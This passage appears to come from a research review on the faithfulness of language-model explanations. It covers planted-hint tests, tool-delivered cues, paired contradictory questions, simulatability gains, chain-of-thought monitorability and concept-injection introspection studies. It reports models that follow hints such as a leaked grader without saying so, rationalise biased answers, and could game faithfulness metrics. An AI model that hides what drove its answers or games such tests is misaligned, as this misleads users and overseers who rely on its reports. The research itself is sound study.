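| Grader's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the phrase search and panel found disclosure in 883 cases where Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened only twice. The two methods were measuring different things, since a model can mention a hint without admitting that it affected the answer. For example, a model might write "the professor thinks it's C, but let me work it out", and then arrive at C. The choice of method also changes how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first out of 12 on one and seventh on the other.

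A bare mention may be enough for someone who only wants to know that there was a hint to look into. An explanation of why the model answered C has to say what role the hint played, so the stricter standard is closer to accuracy about the true basis. But a judge applying that standard has only the text, from which it can decide whether the chain presents the answer as depending on the hint. The evidence that the answer did depend on it still comes from the model's switch to that answer.

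The result also depends on whether one checks the chain of thought or the final answer. Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to it in 93% of its chains and none of its answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. The count can't establish that, since a final answer may leave out nearly everything in the chain for brevity. Whatever the reason, a user who reads only the final answer usually wouldn't learn about the hint.

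How often a model mentions a hint also depends on what the hint says. The models Young tested mentioned hints that suggested cheating most often and hints that applied social pressure least often. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A single disclosure rate for a model is therefore an average over the hints the experimenters chose.

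### Cues that the user did not type

In most of these experiments, the hint is in the user's message. A model that works as an agent also calls software tools to fetch emails, files and search results, and any of these could influence its answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions where the hint was the user's preference. In one scenario, the model gives its view on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and the hint reveals the user's politics. The hint could be a plain summary of the user's views or raw material that implied them, such as Slack messages or browsing history. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

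The researchers counted a disclosure only if the chain of thought stated an intention to tailor the answer to the preference. All 15 models disclosed less often when the cue came from a tool than from the user, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. All of them also disclosed less often when they had to infer the preference. Unclear cues don't seem to explain the lower rates, since the 11 models that rated the cues on their own identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time.

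These figures rest on weaker evidence of influence than a switched answer, because the questions had two sides and an answer could match the user's preference by luck. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only scenarios where the model had taken no firm position without the cue, but across all the models, 43% to 58% of answers matched the preference, depending on the condition. If cues from tools influenced a model less, more of its matching answers would be coincidences, and the model would be right not to say it had tailored them. That could explain part of the 77-point gap for OLMo 3.1-32B, which seldom followed cues from tools. It is less likely to explain the results for the GPT-OSS models, which often followed the cues and rarely disclosed it.

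Gema and colleagues also report the share of all answers that followed the preference without saying so:

silent influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

OLMo scores quite well on this measure for tool cues because it rarely follows them, so there are few cases where it could follow one without mentioning it. Even so, silent influence was higher for tool cues than for cues in the user's message on every model, by 3 to 21 points. Instructing the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models mentioned the influence of cues in the user's message less often.

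A bank's model would probably fetch an applicant's file with a tool. If the bank tested disclosure only with hints typed into the prompt, it might well overestimate how often the model discloses what influenced it.

### Contradictions that nobody planted

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 widely used models and one baseline model ordinary comparison questions, without planting a cause in the prompt. They asked each question in both directions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A, so the same answer to both cannot be right. They built 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten answers to each question.

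Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, but with the explanation that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to one question 198 times out of 200 and to the other 126 times out of 200. In other pairs of questions, models used the same argument but changed the facts, such as by giving a film different release dates in the two answers.

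The researchers suspected that the models were biased towards yes or no on certain types of question and then wrote arguments for that answer. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two directions, the model was at least slightly biased towards yes or no across that type of question, and the errors matched the bias. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a modest allowance for thinking, on 0.04% (two pairs).

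Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed to mention three-quarters of the hints it used in Anthropic's experiment. The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Anthropic divided by the cases where a hint had changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all the pairs they asked about, including the great majority where the model had no strong bias or knew the answer well enough to resist it. The 0.04% is good evidence that this model rarely contradicts itself on such questions, but it doesn't measure how often the model would mention a bias that did decide its answer.

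Without a planted cause, it is also harder to say why some pairs failed. Rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, so each explanation could be an accurate account of a different line of reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues raise this possibility. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the lean in the models' activations before the reasoning began, but they say they have not settled the direction of causation. They also treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness; a model that gave the same wrong account of its reasoning in both directions would pass.

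### Whether silence is a falsehood or an omission

All the disclosure rates above count a chain of thought as unfaithful if it leaves out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. Every explanation leaves out some causes, and the hint may be one of them.

They ran the hint test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the chains counted as unfaithful. They then tested those same chains in other ways. In one test, they replaced the chain with three dots. The chain passed if the answer changed, because that meant it had contributed to the answer. More than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful chains passed in many settings, and up to 60% in one. In another test, they trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps and checked whether its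 answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the chains they could test passed. They also found that a chain that never mentions a hint can still carry part of the hint's effect.

This is good evidence that many of the chains affected the models' answers, but weaker evidence that they were accurate. If a hint leads a model to write a bad argument for C, and the argument then leads it to answer C, deleting the argument may well change the answer, even though the model favoured C because of the hint. Angdembay and colleagues found a related problem with a measure that removes reasoning steps one at a time. It tended to give higher faithfulness scores to explanations that human annotators had judged unfaithful. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can solve it again with a step missing, whereas a rationalisation with a step missing no longer leads to the same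 answer. The annotators were also judging from text, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against, so this result isn't conclusive either. But if an explanation has failed the hint test, passing a deletion test doesn't seem to be enough to show that it is faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a model may mention the hint if it gets more chances. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the probability that at least one mentioned the hint. For the professor's opinion, this probability was close to 90% with 16 samples on Google's gemma-3-4b, but it stayed below 50% on the other two models. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or visual patterns.

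The 90% is compatible with a model that leaves out the hint in about seven of every eight explanations. If a model mentions the hint in a share p of its explanations, the chance of at least one mention in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 89% when p is 13% and k is 16. The rate for a single explanation matters more to someone like a loan applicant, who gets only one. The differences between hints are more informative than the 90%, because they suggest that a model can put some influences into words but seldom or never does so with others.

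Zaman and Srivastava are right that an explanation isn't false just because it leaves out the hint. A hint could lead a model to reconsider an option it had dismissed and find a good argument for it, and that argument would be a true but partial account. It could also lead the model to pick the option first and invent an argument afterwards. The test scores both cases the same way. Anthropic's example about fish and cancer looks like the second case, because the model argued for something false and gave no reason for abandoning the correct answer.

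How much an omission matters depends on what someone is asking. A derivation of B may be enough for someone who wants to know what considerations favoured B. But an explanation that omits the hint doesn't show why the model answered B after answering E a moment earlier, because the hint is the only thing that changed. Auditors usually ask this second kind of question, as the bank did about the two applicants with the same debt ratio.

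### Whether the test still works on new models

The test is less informative when a model rarely follows hints. If a model follows a wrong hint on only 2% of 500 questions, there are ten cases to examine. If it discloses the hint in five of them, its true disclosure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. Those ten cases may also be unusual.

Anthropic dropped the test, and its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report it published with the model, included no dedicated measure of faithful reasoning in its place. The company explained that its best tests had relied on subtle misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw in recent models.

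That seems to have been an overstatement. Later Claude models follow wrong hints less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but they still follow some, and a leaked grader sways Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than a user's opinion does. Open-weight models still follow hints often. The 12 that Young tested in early 2026 switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs, averaged across the hints. The test has probably become less precise, but not useless, for the models that follow hints least. A model that has learned to ignore crude hints may still respond to subtler influences that nobody has thought to plant, and ignoring the crude ones is no evidence about whether it would disclose the subtler ones.

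### What developers report

Anthropic has since resumed publishing a measure of faithfulness. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), its recent system cards include a score for unfaithful thinking from a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. The scores show some unfaithful thinking in every model, and less in the more powerful ones.

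OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggests that the model's chain of thought is less faithful than its predecessor's in some scenarios. OpenAI also reports a substantial drop in monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. It measures this partly by giving monitors the model's actions alone, its reasoning alone, or both, and comparing what they catch. Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish similar comparisons. These comparisons are useful, but unlike the hint test, they don't measure whether a model mentions a known cause of its answer. A chain of thought could help a monitor catch sabotage and still leave out the reason a model turned down a loan application.

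Davies and Bearman audited what the developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and concluded that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. They wanted tests for three failures. Planted hints can reveal reasoning that a model made up to fit its answer. Deleting or altering steps can show whether the written reasoning contributes to the answer, and paraphrasing can reveal whether a model has hidden information in its exact choice of words. Anthropic and OpenAI each cover part of this, but in different ways, so nobody can compare their results directly. Google DeepMind's safety reports don't systematically cover faithfulness.

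Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly because developers might then train their models to pass them. They do ask for scores from before and after the later stages of training, which would show whether that training made the explanations less faithful. They also want qualified outsiders to have access to the models' raw reasoning, because outsiders can't check a developer's scores without it.

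## Testing explanations by whether they help predict the model's behaviour

A planted hint can only test whether a model mentions a cause that the experimenters thought of, and the test is less precise for models that seldom follow hints. Another approach judges an explanation by whether it helps people predict the model's answers on similar inputs. For example, if a model's explanation for rejecting a loan application is that the income was too low, a bank can raise the income and run the application again to see whether the decision changes as people expected. This works even if nobody knows why the model made the first decision.

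### Counterfactual simulatability

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging a model's explanation by whether it helps people predict the model's answers to related questions. They called this property counterfactual simulatability. A counterfactual input is a changed version of the original, and to simulate a model is to work out its answer without running it. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who read this would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly isn't hard to find.

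For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions, and human annotators set aside any question the explanation didn't imply an answer to. Precision was the share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matched the answer the explained model gave. On yes/no questions that took several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Chains of thought were no more precise than post-hoc explanations. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (about 0.02, compared with about 0.38 between two people's plausibility ratings), so readers could not have identified the precise explanations by how plausible they sounded.

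But a precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanation helped unless we know how well the same reader would have done without it. Random guessing gives 50% on a yes/no question, and someone who had seen only the original question and answer might do much better than that.

### How much the explanation adds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and colleagues, supplies that comparison. A model receives a record, such as a description of a patient, and gives a yes/no answer with an explanation. A second model, the predictor, sees the record and the answer, and predicts how the first model will answer a slightly different record. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then run the second record through the first model to find out which predictions were right, and calculate the normalized simulatability gain:

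gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations remove a net 30% of its errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the predictor does better without the explanations.

The result depends on how the second record differs from the first. Changing one attribute at a time can produce an impossible record, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40, so the researchers paired existing records that differed in at most two attributes. These came from six public datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, and responses to a bank's marketing. For a seventh dataset, they generated moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.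 They took 1,000 pairs from each dataset and used five predictors to test 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. The gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, also a small model. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%. Size mattered among the weakest models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. Some of the remaining error arose because models answered inconsistently, which makes perfect prediction impossible even with good explanations. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would have reached a gain of about 78%, compared with 36% using the explanations.

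Part of the gain may come from correcting the predictors' tendency, without explanations, to predict that too many answers would change. One predictor, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18%. The researchers count that correction as a benefit of the explanations, but any confident-sounding explanation might have had some of the same effect. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

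### Explanations borrowed from another model

The researchers therefore ran a cross-model control. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, and measured the gain again.

| Model family | Gain with own explanations | Gain with borrowed explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
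| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

One example shows why a model's own explanation can be more useful for predicting its behaviour than another model's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been there less than two years, while Claude stressed that her pay and position were low for her age and degree. When a second record gave her a longer tenure and a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' answers about the second record right when they read each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

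Models' own explanations helped the predictors more than the swapped-in ones in every family, by margins too consistent to be due to chance. This was true even for Gemma 3, whose models write no hidden reasoning that they could copy from. But the table also shows that roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained after the swap, so most of what the predictors learned was the sort of thing any capable model would say about such a case. Without explanations, the predictors were wrong a little under 30% of the time, so the 4.3-point advantage for GPT-5 means about one more correct prediction in every hundred.

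The paper concludes that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs, but its control doesn't support so strong a claim. The borrowed explanations came from models explaining their own answers, and those models had not seen how GPT-5.2 or any other model answered the rest of the questions. The observers in the study by Morris and colleagues, by contrast, had seen all of a person's choices. A stronger control would be a model that had studied a few hundred of GPT-5.2's answers. Such a model might explain them as well as GPT-5.2 does.

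### Explanations that mislead every predictor

In the same experiment, the researchers called an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors predicted the wrong answer after reading it. The rate of highly misleading explanations was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving, which would create a new danger for people outside the car. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, after citing a principle against actively harming others. Both models spared the women each time, which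 fits a preference for saving women that neither explanation mentions. However, a single answer to each version can't rule out chance.

Such cases can occur regularly even when explanations greatly improve accuracy on average. Out of 100 predictions about GPT-5.2, a typical predictor gets 72 or 73 right without explanations and 82 with them. The net improvement might consist of 15 corrected mistakes and five new ones. With explanations, 18 predictions are still wrong, and in about eight of those cases every other predictor is wrong too, so a second predictor would miss many of the first one's errors. "Misleading" is sometimes too strong a word for these cases, because the count includes some where the predictors may have been wrong before reading the explanation and some where the model answered inconsistently.

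A regulator who reads hundreds of explanations to learn how a model treats a type of case can expect them to help on average. A loan applicant has only one explanation and can't tell from the average whether it is one of the bad ones. The model's stated confidence can help somewhat with that. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence, its explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for medium confidence and 2.9 for low. The other proprietary models also had larger gains at high confidence than at medium, but the small open-weight models showed no consistent pattern. Across all the models, stated confidence did not predict whether the answers themselves were correct.

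### Whether the misleading explanations conceal something

The researchers tested whether models give misleading explanations to hide reasons that people would object to. They calculated how much more often an explanation was highly misleading when a given attribute differed between the two records. In the income data, a difference in education made this 1.6 times as likely, and a difference in occupation about 1.3 times. Differences in race, sex or age had no effect. A model covering up discrimination should have produced the opposite pattern. In the breast cancer data, radiation therapy had the largest effect, at 1.8 times. The researchers think that most failures reflect the difficulty of putting into words how the relevant facts combine.

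This is good evidence that concealment is not the main cause, but weaker evidence that it never happens. If race seldom changes a model's answer, the model could leave race out every time it did matter without much effect on the overall ratio. An influence as slight as that of religion in the loan study by Arcuschin and colleagues could easily go unnoticed here. Individual cases do look suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White woman who had never married and worked as an executive manager earned over $50,000, citing mainly her occupation. It reversed the prediction for a Black, divorced woman with the same job. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once, it is impossible to tell which mattered.

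Explanations also helped least on questions about social attributes. The average gain was 42.8% on the diabetes data but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where it was negative for all four Gemma models. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4%, so predictors did considerably worse after reading the model's explanations. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, the gains were 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. A good score on medical records is therefore little evidence that a model's explanations would help a bank detect discrimination.

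### Knowing the direction but not the threshold

Models do much worse when they have to state the counterfactual themselves. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models what would have to be different for their answer to change. The tasks were simple enough to test every possible input. In the income task, the only inputs were age and education, and the researchers collected each model's prediction for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where its answer switched.

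Without further instructions, the models almost always proposed a change that did reverse the answer (97% of the time on the income data), but the change was usually far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make it value a house at over $1.5 million, it described the biggest house the task allowed in 46% of cases, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Those answers were correct but almost useless for learning what o3 looks for in a house.

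The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work. The models tended to propose changes that were too small, and on the income data only 36% of their proposals reversed the answer. Across all the tasks, they found the true minimum about 15% of the time. Random variation does not explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91% of the failed proposals from Llama 3.3 70B failed under every wording.

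This doesn't contradict the positive results. Knowing that tenure weighed heavily in a model's decision about an employee helps a great deal in predicting whether the decision will change as tenure grows, even if the model can't correctly state how many years would be enough. But rejected loan applicants often want the exact threshold. If a bank's model told applicants the smallest rise in income that would get them approved, and was as inaccurate as these models were, nearly two in three of those who met the target would be rejected again. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may report their thresholds more accurately.

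### How a model could score well without informing anyone

Developers are likely to optimise any measure they publish, so it matters whether a model could raise its score without becoming more informative. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, studied this in tests that insert a word into a question and check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the word. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B was asked whether a text implied that an old man was outdoors. At first, the model was nearly certain that the text left this open. When a building in the text was described as "greyish", the model became 94% confident that he was outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only that he was sweeping the ground, not the added word.

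An earlier version of the test counted how often explanations mentioned the words that had changed an answer, much as a disclosure rate does for hints. Siegel and colleagues prove that a model could get a perfect score by repeating the entire question in every explanation. They replace the count with the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that repeats everything gets no credit on this measure, because its explanations don't distinguish the words that mattered from those that didn't.

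The correlation has its own drawback, because it depends on how common the influential cases are, even if the explainer behaves in exactly the same way. The bank's explainer B names postcode in 80% of the cases that postcode decided and in 20% of the others. Its correlation is 0.51 if postcode decided 20% of the cases, 0.60 if it decided half, and 0.17 if it decided 1.4%. A rate as low as 1.4% is realistic, because on one of the datasets only that share of the inserted words changed Qwen's answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore also asked models for explanations of several lengths, plotted how often they mentioned influential words against how often they mentioned irrelevant ones, and measured the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 for an uninformative explainer and 1 for a perfect one, however rare the influential words are.

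Siegel and colleagues ran these tests on 75 models from 13 families. Larger models scored higher within each family, and all the measures rose with the models' accuracy on the tasks. The trend was clearer than in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, perhaps because many of the 75 models were small. Siegel and colleagues warn against extrapolating from it. Their questions tested common sense, where the real reason for a good answer is usually also an acceptable one. A model under pressure to please people could learn to explain itself faithfully except when they would disapprove of its reasons. It could also exploit the test's design, for instance by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs, since the experimenters insert no other words. This warning matters more now that *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) has used a version of the correlation as a training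 reward.

Tests that rely on a predictor have different weaknesses. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers with the help of several kinds of explanation. On several datasets, a predictor that knew only the task and the names of the categories agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time. It was mostly classifying the texts itself, and the explanations changed few of its predictions. When the researchers renamed the categories "Class 1" and "Class 2", the most successful explanation just gave the real name of each category, which shows nothing about how the classifier works. Normalized simulatability gain avoids the first problem by subtracting how well the predictor does without explanations. But if predictors make little use of explanations, the gain will understate how much information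 the explanations contain. Human readers might use them differently. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) made a similar before-and-after comparison with people as well as models, and Mayne and Kang's team also describe its results as positive.

### Whether the explanation says enough

An explanation can improve predictions and still leave out much of what decided the case. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) tests whether explanations are sufficient, meaning they contain enough to account for the output. The model explains its answer, writes other inputs that could have had the same explanation, and then answers those. If "low income" were a sufficient explanation for rejecting an applicant, the model should also reject the other low-income applicants it invented. If it approves some of them, something else must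 have contributed to the original decision.

The model chooses the alternative inputs itself, which should make the test easy to pass. But Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient, and that larger or more accurate models did little better. The researchers could predict the best and worst scores from the model's activations, so a developer might one day be able to flag the poorest explanations automatically.

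Explanations can be generally insufficient for predicting a model's behaviour and still remove a third of prediction errors. If two factors decide a case and the explanation names only one, a reader will predict better than before but still be wrong whenever the other factor changes. Bad explanations would fail the sufficiency test, but so would accurate ones that are too brief. The finding is a stronger reason to doubt that an explanation is complete than to doubt that it is informative.

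Nguyen and colleagues also prove that unless an explanation completely fixes the output, it can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another. A bank's judgement of its model's explanations could therefore change if it began lending in a different region. Measurements of simulatability gain vary in a similar way. For Qwen3-32B, the gain shrank as the records in each pair grew less alike. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined odd behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended requests, and found that explanations from two ordinary Qwen models did not help any of the five predictors.

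Open-ended output is also harder to score. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that explains that a news summary should include the key event. A reader could then predict that a summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but could not predict the summary's wording. The strongest positive results come from short records with two possible answers, which are very different from much of what people ask language models to do.

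### What successful prediction leaves open about grounding

Suppose GPT-5.2 learned in training that new employees tend to leave. This generalisation could lead it to predict that the saleswoman will leave and, separately, to write "short tenure" when asked for a reason. The explanation would help a reader predict the model's other answers, because the same generalisation would shape both. But the explanation would not be based on the decision about this particular woman. This could account for the advantage of models' own explanations over those of other models as well as introspection could, since models from different companies may have learned somewhat different generalisations about why people leave their jobs.

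Grounding doesn't guarantee successful prediction either. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader also needs its estimate of the bill's weight. The explanation could therefore report the comparison accurately and still not give the reader enough information to predict the new answer.

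*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that no amount of behavioural evidence can show how a model produced its explanation. If an explanation omits a cause that changed the answer, the process that wrote the explanation may never have used that cause, or may have used it without naming it, and the text would look the same. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests the factors that models cite by changing them and checking the answer, but acknowledges that its scores don't reveal the internal computation.

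A reliabilist could reply that a bank needs only good predictions. That is fair as long as the model's general views match its actual decisions, but a test on ordinary pairs of records may include few cases where they differ. To find out whether an explanation depends on the general views or the actual decisions, researchers have to change the model's internal state while keeping the visible text the same.

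## Testing whether reports depend on the internal states they describe

Suppose researchers increased the weight that the bank's model gave to the postcode while it processed an application, without changing the form. If the decision stayed the same but the model's stated reason changed from income to postcode, the new reason must have resulted from the change inside the network, since the form was the same. The experiment that transplanted a model's stored state from one run into another used the same principle.

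A model can correctly report a measured internal state without observing it, if it can infer the state from the text. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B read short first-person sentences about good and bad behaviour. The experimenters labelled each sentence according to the activations it produced. Given some labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences, which looked like evidence that it could observe its own activations. But in one version of the task, simple classifiers given only the input words, before the network had processed them, did as well or better. In another version, Singh and colleagues derived the labels from an arbitrary pattern of activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving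 the more common label.

### Concept injection

Lindsey avoids the problem by creating the internal state instead of measuring it. The method, called concept injection, starts with a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a concept such as bread. To get one, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it responded, and subtracted its average activations for the same prompt with other words:

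bread vector = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

In a new conversation, a prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On the injection trials, Lindsey adds the vector to the activations at one layer of the network, from just before the question until the end of the response:

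new activations = old activations + strength × bread vector

On the control trials, the model receives the same prompt and Lindsey injects nothing. In one injection trial, the vector came from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, and connected it with loudness or shouting.

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria. Two of them are accuracy and grounding. The other two are:

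- **Internality.** The state influences the description inside the network and not through text the model has already written. A model that works out its temperature from an odd sentence it wrote about elephants fails this one.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers the fact about its own state before putting it into words.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose an injection makes "love" the most probable next word, and the model is asked what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then produce "love" because of the injection. The answer would be correct, but the model would not have recognised anything about itself before producing the word. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether there is an unexpected thought, because an impulse to say "love" does not by itself lead to the answer "yes". Lindsey regards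 this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have demonstrated that the criterion is met.

A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought, named the right concept, answered coherently, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. None of the Claude models then in public use reported an injection in 100 control trials.

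The model failed in different ways depending on the strength of the injection. When the injection was weak, it usually denied detecting an injected thought. Strong injections could overwhelm it. After one of "dust", it described a faint speck of dust as though it could see one. In some trials, the concept influenced the response but the model still denied detecting anything. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote that it detected no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

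Lindsey also checked some simpler explanations for the successes. Injections did not similarly increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose answer is no, which they should have done if they just made the model more likely to say yes. To test whether the model was claiming detections as an excuse to talk about a concept such as bread, Lindsey added an instruction to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18%.

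### What a rate of one in five is worth

With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. A "yes" from Opus 4.1 in this experiment was therefore good evidence of an injection. But the model failed to detect most injections, so a "no" was only weak evidence that nothing had been injected.

The strength of each answer as evidence depends on both rates. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how the two rates change together in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma 3 27B, first as released and then after removing the pattern of activations that leads it to refuse requests. They suspected that training a model to deny having thoughts also suppresses true reports. The last three rows of the table follow from their figures.

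| | Gemma 3 27B as released | With refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an injection when there was one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reports an injection when there was none | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Difference in points | 10.8 | 56.5 |
| Share of "yes" answers that are right, if half the trials have an injection | 100% | 90% |
| Share of "no" answers that are wrong, if half the trials have an injection | 47% | 28% |

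The altered model is much better at telling the two kinds of trial apart. But if only one trial in 100 had an injection, about 92% of its "yes" answers would be false alarms. The chance that a "yes" is correct depends on how common the reported state is, as with explainer B's reports of postcode.

The ability also depends on how developers train the model. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma reported injections on about 42% of control trials and about as often on injection trials, so its reports did not show whether an injection had occurred. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish every stage of its training, the ability first appeared when they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and training on good answers alone did not produce it.

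The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, and stopped injecting them before asking about them. When they asked without further explanation, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When they first gave the model a document explaining how it might have access to its earlier states, these probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. With the same document, the model's accuracy was 84% when they told it, falsely, that they had retrained it on the concept, and 70% when they told it the truth. Guessing would give 50%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

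Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also looked at how the Qwen model would have answered if its processing had stopped at an earlier layer. With the document in the prompt, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, and the final layers then reduced it. So a model's layers can contain information about an injection even when the model answers "no". Similarly, if the bank's model never mentions religion, the network may still contain a usable record of religion's influence.

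### Which parts of a report are grounded

Concept injection is strong evidence that models' reports about themselves can be grounded, but much weaker evidence about any one report, even a successful one. Opus 4.1's reports often added that the injected thought felt intense or stood out unnaturally. Lindsey had verified only that a concept was injected and which one it was, and warns that the rest may have been made up. A reader couldn't tell from the wording which parts were grounded.

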